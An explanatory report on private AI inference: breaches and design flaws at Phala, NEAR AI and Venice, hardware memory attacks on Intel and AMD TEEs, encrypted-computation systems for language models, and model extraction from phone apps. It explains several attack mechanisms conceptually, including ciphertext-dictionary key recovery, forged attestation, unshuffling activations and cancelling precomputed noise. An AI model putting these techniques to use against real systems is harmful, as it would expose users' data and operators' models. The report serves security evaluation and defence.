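These services can keep their privacy promises only if the operator has switched the protection on, the software inside it has no serious flaw, and attackers cannot extract secrets from the hardware. Each condition has failed. Phala, which runs AI models for other companies, had a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. An intruder got into a protected server at NEAR AI through flawed software, and a design mistake could have let insiders at Venice, a chatbot service, read answers that were supposed to be encrypted. In the laboratory, researchers have extracted secrets from Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

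### Phala's server in developer mode

Phala runs models only inside TEEs, partly to give customers evidence that it keeps its zero-data-retention promise, but it appears to be one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed after Dragos caught thieves using secrets from its test prompts. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) names Phala based on a social-media post. OpenRouter had not identified the three by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*.

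Miller, who audits services of this kind, reports that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. Engineers use such modes for testing because a sealed machine gives them few ways to see what a program is doing. The attackers also broke into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which ran outside the TEE. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

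Attestation could not have revealed the problem with the dashboard, because a report covers only the software inside the TEE. It might have exposed the bypass if a client had required a valid report from that server before sending prompts. But most of Phala's traffic came through the gateway OpenRouter, between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day until 11 November. A gateway's customers normally connect to it rather than to the server behind it, so they have little chance to check that server.

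Reviewers had already warned Phala about problems of this sort. Miller's earlier review, *Is private inference real yet?*, recorded on 5 May 2026 that every Phala model started from a developer version of the operating system, with a remote login for the operator. The machine fingerprinted the start-up script that set up this login, so the attestation report was accurate. Anyone who looked up the fingerprint could find the login and avoid the service, but no client-side check could close the login. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had separately reported that Phala's production traffic passed through software left in a development bypass mode. It is unclear whether the breached server had either of these exact settings.

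### NEAR AI's missing password

Between 6 and 8 November, an intruder got into NEAR AI, which runs the protected model in Brave's assistant, while NEAR AI's TEE was switched on. The intruder got in through SGLang, an open-source program that loads a model and produces its answers. SGLang has control routes, which are addresses where an administrator can send commands while the model is running. One of them accepts new weights, and a flaw in it could cause the data it received to run as code.

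SGLang's developers meant administrators to protect that route with a password, but NEAR AI never set one, according to Miller. The company relied on a proxy, a program that receives outside requests and should pass on only the harmless ones. A flaw in the proxy let an outside request reach a control route. An intruder could then run code inside the TEE, where prompts are in plaintext.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) states that the intruder could have watched requests on that server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. From there the intruder reached other parts of the company's infrastructure and downloaded the account details of about 100 users. The intruder also got the chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents that NEAR AI ran on an older system without a TEE. Exposed logs contained two customers' API keys. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened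 conversations or uploaded files stored in its older chat product.

NEAR AI runs open models, so there were no secret weights to steal. A company with a secret model could lose it the same way, since code running beside the model can usually read the weights as well as the prompts. Encrypting the weights file and limiting the key to attested machines would not help, because the intruder gets in after an attested machine has received the key.

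Attestation did not detect the problem because the server was running the software NEAR AI had published, which was missing a password. The machine takes fingerprints of the software when programs start, so code that an intruder adds later does not necessarily change them. NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing does not protect against flaws in the software running inside it. The company has fixed the flaw on all its servers and plans to examine the software inside the TEE as rigorously as the TEE itself.

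The small company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, nearly found the problem first. It had reviewed every software image NEAR AI released since July, dozens in all. In August it noted that SGLang's control routes required no password, and in September that only the proxy stood between them and the outside. It did not discover that one of the routes could run code or that the proxy would let a request through, and without those facts, a missing password behind a proxy looks more like a minor flaw than an emergency.

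In May, *Is private inference real yet?* had placed NEAR AI one grade above Phala, provided customers used NEAR AI with a particular client program, mainly because NEAR AI recorded every software version change in a public register. The register makes a secret change easy to detect, but it does not help anyone find a mistake in a version NEAR AI announced openly.

### Venice's unprotected key

Venice resells access to models that other companies run, and offers what it calls end-to-end encryption for some of them. As in Cohere's service, the user's software encrypts each question with a sealed machine's public key, so Venice's servers should not be able to read the questions they pass along.

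The answer must also come back encrypted, so the device sends its own public key for the sealed machine to use. In the message format that Venice adopted, which NEAR AI designed and Phala kept for older clients, this key travels in a header outside the encryption. Venice's server rewrites that header on every request. In November, a security researcher known as KTibow pointed out that an insider, or anyone who broke into Venice's servers, could substitute another key and read the answer. KTibow also warned that Venice or Phala could add an instruction for the model to repeat the whole conversation, which would expose the questions as well. Miller describes this as a possible attack and does not report a theft.

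A user who checked the attestation report would have found nothing wrong, because attestation identifies the program but cannot show that the key belongs to the user. The approved program encrypts the answer with whichever key it receives, including an eavesdropper's. Sending the key inside the encrypted question would prevent a simple key swap, because Venice's servers could not alter the key without corrupting the message.

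Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March had missed the flaw, including one by Miller and two by Juraj Bednar, founder of a hackerspace. This is partly because reviewers usually collect the attestation evidence and look for ways the operator could change what runs without the change appearing in the report. Venice's weak point was a piece of data that reached the protected program from outside, so nobody had to change the program itself.

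### What the professional audits covered

Phala, NEAR AI and Venice's encrypted service depend on dstack, an open-source kit for running ordinary programs inside TEEs. Two consultants from the security firm zkSecurity examined parts of it between 26 May and 13 June 2025. Miller knows of no other professional audit of dstack, and no provider in this field that pays outsiders to report flaws in it.

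zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* took under three weeks, which was not enough to cover everything. It recommended further audits of the key management service and of dcap-qvl, the library that checks attestation reports from Intel machines. In January 2026, a researcher reported a critical flaw in that library. The library did not check that Intel's own signing program had produced a report, so it might have accepted one from an unauthorised program. Phala (2026) disclosed the flaw in February after fixing it.

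According to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), an attacker in June used a flaw in the company's cloud service to add a malicious start-up script to some customers' sealed machines, and the script may have read secrets those machines had decrypted. zkSecurity had warned in its audit a year earlier that code running before the main program could leak secrets under the default key service. Phala had responded to the audit's findings in 2025, so the attacker may have found another way to achieve the same result.

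Larger companies can afford more thorough checks, which also find many problems. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues in Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages. Eight of them might have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees. The auditors' first lesson is never to trust data that the attestation fingerprint does not cover. Following much the same advice would have caught the key in Venice's header.

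A company buying such a service should therefore ask which parts the auditors examined and which version they saw. For a service like NEAR AI's, the parts to ask about include the model server and the proxy in front of it, which change far more often than the TEE.

### Physical attacks on server memory

A series of attacks targeted the hardware itself, so better software would not have stopped them. A server's main memory sits on removable modules outside the processor, so the processor encrypts what it writes there. In 2025, two research teams published three attacks that defeat this protection with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the rest of the machine. Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and WireTap and TEE.fail came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. A fourth attack followed in September 2026.

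| Attack | Year | Memory type | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Keys that sign attestation reports for Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a sealed AMD machine |
| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | Under $200 | Control of protected memory and a false fingerprint on Intel TDX |

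SGX is Intel's older technology, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. DDR5 is the generation of memory after DDR4, and today's cloud servers use it, so the first two attacks left some hope that newer machines were safe. Intel's customer notice *TEE.fail* (2025) links WireTap and Battering RAM to the company's third-generation Xeon server processors, but lists the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6 as affected by the TEE.fail attack, which extends the WireTap method.

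Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for spying on memory at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe building theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand instruments, tweezers and a soldering iron. The attack takes three minutes, according to a press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, which would be hard for a burglar, but a cloud operator already has that control.

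TEE.fail works because the memory encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker watching the memory can tell when a value recurs, and can sometimes work out what it is. Suppose a program creates a signature using a secret 256-bit number, which it processes four bits at a time by reading one of 16 entries in a table. If the attacker has learned the ciphertext of every entry, each read reveals four bits, and 64 reads reveal the whole number. The attacker can then calculate the signing key from that number and the signature with simple arithmetic. Chuang and colleagues used this kind of ciphertext dictionary to recover an Intel attestation key from a single signature.

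The weakness results from a tradeoff that let Intel protect much more memory. Intel's older design for personal computers did not encrypt deterministically, but it covered only up to 512 MB, too little for a 140 GB model. To cover as much as a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to a simpler method and gave up some checks against tampering.

### Forged reports and a borrowed GPU

A stolen attestation key does more damage than a stolen prompt. Chuang and colleagues took the key from a processor that had every update installed and Intel's fully trusted status. With it, they could sign a report claiming that any program they chose was running in a genuine TEE, when it was actually running on an unprotected computer.

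The thief can extract the key from their own server, without getting past the physical security of the target data centre. If they also have a model company's encrypted weights and a login that its key service accepts, they can send the service a forged report. A service that trusts any up-to-date Intel processor will then send the data key to the thief's machine, which the loading procedure described earlier was meant to prevent.

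Chuang and colleagues also got past the GPU check without breaking NVIDIA's chip, by presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. The verifier's random number shows that the attestation is fresh, but not that the GPU is attached to the machine being checked. The processor's report is supposed to establish that link, but they could forge that report. They then ran two dstack-based applications, including a chatbot front end, without any protection, and both passed NVIDIA's check.

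DDRop exploits a different gap. The processor can check that the data it reads from memory is properly encrypted, but not that it is the latest version. If a program changes a value from 5 to 9 and the interposer discards the change, the old ciphertext stays in memory and still decrypts to 5. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that, by discarding chosen changes, researchers read a sealed machine's memory on an up-to-date Intel server and switched the machine into debug mode. They demonstrated both only in TDX's default mode. They also replaced the fingerprint taken at start-up, so that a machine under their control could pass as a trusted one. The attacker needs control of the server's software and a short time alone with the hardware.

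Some attacks on the hardware don't require opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone can extract the secret from which an AMD processor derives its attestation key. The attack applies to EPYC Milan, an older generation, so a verifier can reduce the danger by refusing reports from those chips. That means retiring servers that may otherwise work well.

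### Who guards the building?

The chipmakers do not regard the physical attacks as failures of their products. Intel said after TEE.fail that it still considers such attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no countermeasures, for the same reason. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) confirms that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. Current processors may not be fixable anyway, since Intel has indicated that an update cannot change how they encrypt memory.

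This position is reasonable for a company worried about other customers on the same server or an administrator logging in remotely. It is hard to reconcile with an operator's promise that it cannot read users' prompts, because the operator decides who may open the machines. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the Battering RAM team works, names data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible sources of access, and warns that the attack leaves no trace.

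How much this matters depends on whose building the server is in. A large cloud company has locked cages, cameras and a reputation to lose, and a dishonest employee would have to find the right machine among thousands to tamper with it. A small firm renting out spare servers may have none of these safeguards, yet its processors produce equally valid attestation reports. Phala (2025) assured its customers that TEE.fail did not endanger them, but conceded that attestation alone does not prove where a program is running.

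Engineers are therefore trying to add the server's location to the proof. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers check that a server belongs to a known cloud or, more strictly, accept only individual processors known to be in secure buildings. A key stolen from a server in someone's garage would then be useless. The large clouds have not made this easy. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google Cloud's attestation contained no real endorsement by the operator for TDX or SEV-SNP machines. A project called Proof of Cloud relies on outside witnesses instead, so customers have to trust those witnesses.

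### Can a TEE replace end-to-end encryption?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, questioned in September 2026 whether TEEs belong in private messaging. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) write in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that end-to-end encryption gives mathematical support to a company's promise that it cannot read the messages it carries. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the user's phone, but they doubt that a TEE solves the problem for features that need a company's server.

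The failures described above are good reason for that doubt. Meta has no key to ordinary WhatsApp messages, but when a user asks for a summary of unread ones, a machine in a data centre has to decrypt them. The secrecy of those messages then depends on how engineers configured the machine, its software, its chip and whoever can reach its memory modules. Any of these can expose the messages even if the cipher is sound. The user also takes this risk on behalf of the people who wrote the messages.

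Even with these weaknesses, a properly configured TEE protects prompts better than an ordinary server, where an administrator may be able to copy them with a single command. To copy them from a TEE, the administrator has to find a flaw in the protected software or attach hardware to the machine, which takes more skill and carries a greater risk of getting caught.

Miller stresses a second advantage, that outsiders can check the provider's promise. Public logs keep the attestation reports, so an auditor can establish months later what ran on a given day. teemoon could see the missing password in August only because NEAR AI publishes its configuration, which an ordinary provider would keep private. But the intruder could read the same files, and publishing them did not get the password set.

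Nobody yet has good figures on whether TEEs reduce break-ins. Miller notes that providers using them carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, yet apparently account for one of the three companies OpenRouter removed. This is only slight evidence against TEEs, because three companies is a tiny sample and the share of providers tested would be a fairer comparison than the share of traffic. Phala's server was also bypassing its protection when it was breached, so its case is weak evidence about TEEs that are switched on.

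The EFF and the defenders of TEEs are partly comparing TEEs with different alternatives. A chatbot's server has to read the prompt, so the alternative to a TEE is usually a server without that protection, and the TEE is the better choice. A messaging company's server normally reads nothing, so sending messages to a TEE for an AI feature makes them less secure.

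## Can a chatbot compute on data that stays encrypted?

A TEE still has to decrypt the prompt to process it. Two cryptographic methods keep the prompt hidden while computers work on it. In multi-party computation (MPC), several computers each receive a meaningless piece of the prompt and work out the answer together. In homomorphic encryption, one server computes directly on ciphertext and returns an encrypted answer. Both methods now work on real language models, though much more slowly than ordinary computation. Most systems so far hide the prompt but not the weights.

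### Splitting a secret between two servers

Suppose the user's secret input is 7 and the model has to multiply it by a weight of 3. The user's device splits 7 into 12 and −5 and sends each number to a different server, so neither server receives the 7. One server multiplies 12 by 3 to get 36, and the other multiplies −5 by 3 to get −15. The device adds 36 and −15 to get 21, the correct answer.

A server that receives 12 cannot work out the secret, because the other share could be any number. Real systems pick the shares at random from a huge range of whole numbers that wraps round like a clock, so a single share reveals nothing about the secret.

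Multiplying two secret numbers is harder. If the model has to square the 7, each server can square its own share, but 12² = 144 and (−5)² = 25 add up to 169 instead of 49. The missing −120 is 2 × 12 × (−5), which depends on both shares. The servers can compute it without revealing their shares by exchanging messages masked with random numbers, but they need an exchange for every such multiplication. If the model's owner splits the 3 between the servers to keep the weights secret too, even multiplying by a weight requires an exchange.

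These exchanges take up most of the time. Allen and colleagues describe PUMA as the state of the art for running language models this way. It takes about five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights. The method protects the data only if the servers' operators do not cooperate against the user, since anyone with both shares can add them to recover the data. Two independent companies would have to run the servers, and a court order or a break-in at only one would yield nothing readable.

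### Arithmetic on ciphertext

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. In the earlier example, multiplying numbers encrypted with an ordinary cipher gave 80 instead of 42. A homomorphic scheme keeps enough structure in the ciphertext that arithmetic on it gives the correct answer after decryption.

A toy version shows how. The device's secret key is 10,007. To encrypt 7, the device multiplies it by 100 and adds a small random error of 2, which gives 702. It then adds a random multiple of the key, say 5 × 10,007 = 50,035, and sends the server the total, 50,737. The server multiplies this by 3 and returns 152,211. The device divides the result by its key, keeps the remainder of 2,106, and divides that by 100 to get 21.06, which it rounds to 21.

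This toy is too simple to be secure, but CKKS, the scheme behind most encrypted language models, works similarly. Its security depends on equations with small errors, like those behind ML-KEM. It packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and calculates with all of them at once, giving approximate results. Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, states that unless someone breaks the cryptography, the server never gets "even a single bit of information" about the inputs, the outputs or anything in between.

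The errors grow with every step. Multiplying by 3 raised the toy's error from 2 to 6. Squaring the ciphertext would square the 702 inside it, and the result, 492,804, is larger than the key, so the remainder would be wrong. A ciphertext therefore allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row. After that, the server has to run bootstrapping, a procedure that refreshes the ciphertext without decrypting it. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) describes bootstrapping as extremely compute-intensive and often the main bottleneck.

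### Why softmax is the expensive part

A language model mostly multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the results, which both methods handle fairly well. Between those steps, the model applies non-linear functions. It needs them because a series of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer.

One of these functions is softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions. The model uses it to set how strongly each earlier token influences the current one. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to about 11.1, so the proportions are 67%, 24% and 9%.

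CKKS can add and multiply but cannot divide or raise e to a power, so the server has to approximate both. Lim and colleagues describe replacing eˣ with (1 + x/128)¹²⁸, which takes only seven squarings because 2⁷ is 128. For x = 1 this gives 2.708, close to the true 2.718. To divide, the server can start with a guess and improve it. To find 1/11, it might guess 0.1. The next guess is 0.1 × (2 − 11 × 0.1) = 0.09, and the next is 0.09 × (2 − 11 × 0.09) = 0.0909, which is correct to four decimal places.

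Each squaring and each improved guess uses up some of the multiplications the ciphertext allows, so these functions are the reason bootstrapping is needed so often. MPC has a similar problem because each of these multiplications involves secret numbers and requires another exchange between the servers.

The approximations also fail outside a certain range. At x = −300, eˣ is practically zero, but the formula above gives about 3 × 10¹⁶. Engineers must therefore know in advance how large the numbers inside the model will get. A few are usually far larger than the rest, so Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, use a version of the model whose weights have been adjusted to spread those extremes over many positions. They found that two large collections of ordinary text produced similar ranges overall, but individual prompts could still fall outside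 them.

Another option is to replace the awkward functions with simpler ones and retrain the model. Lim and colleagues compare the results on BERT-Base, a small, older model that analyses text instead of writing it. One pass through the model took 602 seconds with THOR, a system that approximates the original functions, and 344 seconds with Powerformer, which replaces some of them. Tricycle kept the original functions and took about 101 seconds, so it is possible to save time without replacing them.

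### From one pass to a whole answer

Themis, a system by Fan and colleagues, runs Llama-3-8B, an openly available model with eight billion weights. It took 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one NVIDIA H100, a GPU from the generation before the B200. THOR's method took 1,652 seconds on the same task and hardware. Both times cover a single pass through the model, and a chatbot needs another pass for every token it writes.

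Ordinary chatbots save time by storing intermediate results for earlier tokens, so each new pass processes only one token. This is awkward under encryption because the stored results grow with the answer, and earlier methods of packing numbers into ciphertexts assumed a fixed size. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) found an efficient way to add to the encrypted store, and produced each token from Llama-3-8B in under 100 seconds on a GPU.

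The server also has to choose the next token from scores it cannot read. It can instead send the encrypted scores to the user's device, which decrypts them, picks a token and sends it back encrypted, but then the device has to stay online throughout. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system that keeps the whole process on the server. Running GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, on one H100 GPU, the system took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and 544 seconds for each token. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take more than 16 hours.

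### Belfort's encrypted chatbot

Belfort, a company that grew out of the Belgian cryptography laboratory COSIC, released a much faster system called Bel-0 on 30 November 2026. It runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight B200 GPUs. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) reports that the system starts answering within five seconds and then writes about two tokens per second, more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. Belfort's *Current limitations* puts the speed more exactly at 1.7 tokens per second, so a 100-token answer takes about a minute.

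| System | Method | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | MPC | LLaMA-7B | About 5 minutes per token |
| Themis | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | 366 seconds for one pass over 128 tokens |
| Cachemir | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | Under 100 seconds per token |
| Kanpak and Unat's system | Homomorphic encryption | GPT-2 small | 544 seconds per token |
| Bel-0 | Homomorphic encryption | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 seconds per token |

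The hardware and tasks differ too much for an exact ranking, and Bel-0 benefits from eight newer GPUs. Even so, it cuts the time to generate encrypted text from minutes per token to less than a second.

All users of the public preview share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed, the starting value from which anyone can generate that key. Anyone who obtains an encrypted prompt, including Belfort, can therefore decrypt it. This contradicts De Poorter's promise, also made in the announcement, that only the user holds the key to read the answer. The chat page has a warning not to submit real sensitive data, but buttons a little above it invite visitors to try a sensitive question about lab results or named clients.

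The shared key is only for convenience, and testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys. Individual keys are less convenient because the server needs about 45 GB of evaluation keys for each secret key, which let it compute on the ciphertext but not decrypt it. Each user would have to upload them only once, but that would take five hours at 20 megabits per second.

The preview accepts prompts of up to 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, so a user could not paste in pages from the staff handbook. The prompt and answer together can have at most 513 tokens. Bel-0 cannot take follow-up questions, and it handles one request at a time. Belfort estimates that a dollar would buy 2,800 tokens if several users shared a GPU. That is about 36 cents per thousand tokens, at least 70 times RAND's figure for running an ordinary model. Belfort suggests using Bel-0 for work that can run overnight, such as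 classifying or summarising confidential records.

Even with individual keys, the server would still receive the user's network address and the time and size of each request, and the user would have to trust the software that encrypts the prompt. Bel-0 also does not prove that the server ran the right model. A dishonest operator could run a smaller one to save money and return its answer correctly encrypted.

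Zero-knowledge proofs could close this gap, because they let a server prove that it performed a particular calculation without revealing the secrets involved. They are even less practical for large models than homomorphic encryption is. Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which producing such a proof took about a minute for a network with 18 million weights. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 400 times as many weights.

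Homomorphic encryption is closer to everyday use for small, specialised models. Google has published examples including a credit card fraud detector and a recommendation system, each timed on a single processor thread instead of a rack of GPUs. With the fraud detector, a bank could check its customers' transactions on a server that cannot read them.

### Adding noise that the TEE can remove

Other researchers still trust some hardware in exchange for speed. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) divides the model between a TEE on the main processor and an ordinary GPU that the service provider can inspect. The GPU does the large multiplications, which it can do much faster, and the TEE does the rest.

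The TEE disguises each number before sending it to the GPU. To multiply 7 by 3, it could add a random number, such as 100, and send 107. The GPU multiplies 107 by 3 and returns 321. The TEE has already computed that the 100 contributes 300, so it subtracts 300 and gets 21. An older system called Slalom also does this, using masks that act like a cipher, but it has to convert the model's numbers to whole numbers first, which makes the answers less accurate.

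SpliTEE keeps the decimals, so it has to limit the noise. If a computer stores only seven digits of each number, adding 1,000,000 to 7.123 gives 1,000,007, and subtracting the million leaves 7, so the decimals are lost. Too much noise damages the answer, but too little exposes the prompt. Batan Arachchige and colleagues set the amount using differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the noisy numbers can reveal about the original ones.

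To test whether the noise was needed, they trained a model to reconstruct prompts from the numbers the GPU receives. It recovered prompts with almost 80% accuracy without noise, but with noise it did no better than guessing tokens that are common in any prompt, even though its training included noisy examples. On two models, with three and four billion weights, SpliTEE was nearly twice as fast as running everything inside the processor's TEE and up to 43% faster than Slalom.

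The comparison leaves out GPUs with a built-in confidential mode, which often slows them by only a few percent, as Asad and Grunseid's measurements showed. SpliTEE is therefore most useful on the many GPUs that lack such a mode. It assumes that the GPU's operator follows the instructions and only tries to read the data. An attack that breaks the TEE would still expose the prompt.

### Shuffled activations and how to unshuffle them

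Some proposals disguise the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes from the prompt, by shuffling them in a secret order instead of encrypting them or adding carefully measured noise. Many non-linear functions treat each number separately, so an untrusted server can apply them to the shuffled list in plaintext and the user's side can restore the order afterwards. This avoids much of the overhead of MPC.

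Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden No More*, recovered the original prompts almost perfectly from shuffled activations and broke three published schemes. Shuffling seems secure because a list of 3,000 numbers has an astronomical number of possible orders.

The attack recovers the prompt one token at a time, without searching through the possible orders. A chatbot's model processes text from left to right, so the activations for the first token depend on that token alone. An attacker who has the same model can run it on every token in its vocabulary to find the one that produces matching activations. The attacker then keeps that token and tries every possibility for the second, and so on. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a 100-token prompt would take at most about five million trials, which a GPU can easily run.

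Shuffling the numbers does little to stop an attacker, who can compare sorted lists and ignore the secret order. If the activations for one token are 0.3, −1.2 and 0.8, and the server receives 0.8, 0.3 and −1.2, both lists sort to −1.2, 0.3 and 0.8. Homomorphic encryption prevents this comparison because the server never has readable activations.

TwinShield, a more recent system that combines a TEE with a GPU, protects some of its steps by shuffling numbers and multiplying them by secret values. Batan Arachchige and colleagues do not report breaking this method, but they call it improvised and vulnerable to algebraic attacks, and note that its designers offer no security proof for it. Because the earlier schemes were broken, there is good reason to ask for a proof before using this kind of method to protect medical records.

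### Who is protected from whom?

These methods mostly protect the user from the provider. In both Themis and Cachemir, the server holds the weights unencrypted. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public and don't try to protect them. Yu and colleagues want to hide them from the user, but an intruder on the server could copy them as easily as from an ordinary chatbot. SpliTEE also aims to keep prompts private, and its untrusted GPU multiplies by weights it can read.

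Encrypting the weights as well would turn every multiplication by a weight into a multiplication of two ciphertexts, which is much slower. In the usual schemes, both ciphertexts would also have to be under the same key, so a user with the key to the answers could decrypt a stolen copy of the weights. MPC can protect both the weights and the prompt, because the owner can split the weights between the servers just as the user splits the prompt. A thief would then have to break into both servers to get the weights, unless the owner keeps a complete copy elsewhere that the thief could steal instead.

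Hiding the prompt from the server does not protect the model from the user, as an early shortcut shows. Around 2024, running a whole language model on encrypted data was too slow to be practical, so ConcreteML, an open-source toolkit, did this for only a small part of GPT-2 small. The user ran the rest on their own computer and sent encrypted activations to the server, which computed the remaining part. This was supposed to keep the owner in control of the model, because nobody could run it without the server's part.

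Folkerts and Tsoutsos, in *Testing Robustness of Homomorphically Encrypted Split Model LLMs*, copied the missing part by sending random inputs and training a replica on the decrypted outputs. The part contained about 147,000 weights, and each query returned 512 numbers, so 1,000 queries gave them more than half a million numbers to fit, which was enough for a close copy. The encryption still worked as designed, because it protects the user's data from the server and does not stop a user from copying the weights.

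Encrypting the whole model makes this attack much harder, because the user gets only the final output instead of the result of a single step. The user could still train an imitation on those outputs, and a system that sends the user all the scores for each token reveals more than an ordinary chatbot that returns only text. The provider would also find such copying harder to detect, because it cannot read the queries.

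## Can a model be hidden from the person whose device runs it?

Some companies let users run the whole model on their own devices. A chatbot on a phone works without an internet connection and can keep the user's questions on the phone. A hospital may want a model on its own server for similar reasons. In both cases, the device has to hold both the encrypted weights and the key to them.

This makes the device's owner much harder to stop than someone who steals a backup. The owner can use debugging tools to watch programs as they run and copy their memory, and can take as long as necessary.

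OpenVINO, Intel's free software for running models on ordinary computers, does not decrypt models, so the developer's program has to do it first. In the sample code in OpenVINO's guide, the program takes a password from the user, decrypts the model into a temporary block of memory and passes that block to OpenVINO. The file on the disk stays encrypted, but anyone who copies the block gets the model. The guide suggests using Intel SGX to protect the decryption secrets and tie them to one device. This can stop the device's owner from opening the file on another computer, but not from copying the weights once they are in ordinary memory.

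### What researchers took from phone apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known study of how well apps protect their models. It examined 46,753 Android apps from US and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone, often to recognise faces or read identity cards. In 602 of these apps (41%), the model was an unencrypted file that anyone could get by unpacking the app. The figures are several years old, and the models were much smaller than those behind chatbots.

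The other 866 apps appeared to encrypt their models. Sun and colleagues selected 82 of them and tried to copy the decrypted models from memory. They mainly did this by copying large blocks of memory just before the app released them, because by then the app had decrypted and loaded the model. They got the model running in only 29 apps, partly because some apps required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the 29 (62%, although the paper gives 66%). Many apps used the same purchased models, so these 18 recoveries exposed the models in 347 apps.

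The sample is small, and the researchers chose the Chinese apps partly for their popularity, so 62% is only a rough estimate of the share of encrypted models a thief could have copied. They also deliberately kept the attack simple, and a more skilled attacker might have recovered some of the other 11. Extra encryption did not protect the models in two of the apps. One app encrypted its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too, and the other encrypted its decryption code, but both still had the plaintext models in memory.

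Later researchers automated more of the work with DeMistify, a tool that finds the model in an app and writes scripts to run it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, reports that DeMistify reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%). The review also describes a large study that extracted 49% of models directly from app packages. In that study, methods for copying models from memory or inferring them from side channels worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. Encryption therefore still makes theft harder, especially for someone who relies on a ready-made tool.

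An attacker who examines one app closely has a better chance of extracting its model. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes how researchers extracted a model from SafetyCore, an Android component that checks images for sensitive content, just by analysing its files. Encryption alone would not have stopped them, because most programs that run models are open source. An attacker can find the function that loads a model and copy its decrypted contents there.

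### Locking a model with a key in hardware

The most direct solution is to run the whole model inside a TEE, which the device's owner cannot normally read. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this with TrustZone, the TEE in many phone processors. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for models on phones, reports that with this system users wait 5–28% longer for the first token of an answer and 1–5% longer for each later one. The slowdown is modest, but the system needs protected access to the phone's AI chip, and app developers do not yet have a widely adopted way to set this up.

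Model locking puts much less inside the TEE. The owner alters the weights so that the model works badly, and hides the information needed to correct it. In NNSplitter, protecting 0.002% of the weights reduced the accuracy of a stolen model to 10%. But the device has to combine the hidden part with the rest whenever an authorised user runs the model, and Huang and colleagues warn that this may expose enough for an attacker to recover it.

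TransLinkGuard, a locking system for language models, shuffles the weights into a secret order and keeps that order in the TEE. An ordinary GPU does the large multiplications. Before each protected multiplication, the TEE has to put the activations into the same secret order. The device's owner could discover the order by comparing the activations before and after shuffling, so the TEE also adds random noise and later subtracts its effect, as SpliTEE does.

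Calculating the noise's effect from scratch takes as much work as the multiplication the TEE was meant to avoid. A faster version prepares a few lists of noise and their effects in advance, then mixes them in random proportions each time. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, showed that this shortcut lets an attacker undo the lock.

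Suppose the TEE has prepared only one list of noise, (1, 2). Every mask is then a multiple of that list, such as (3, 6) or (10, 20). If the activations are 7 and 4, the GPU receives 10 and 10 with the first mask, and 17 and 24 with the second. Doubling the first number and subtracting the second gives 10 both times, the same result as for the original 7 and 4, because the noise cancels. In practice, the TEE mixes several lists of thousands of numbers each, but many combinations still cancel the noise, and an attacker can use them to work out the secret order.

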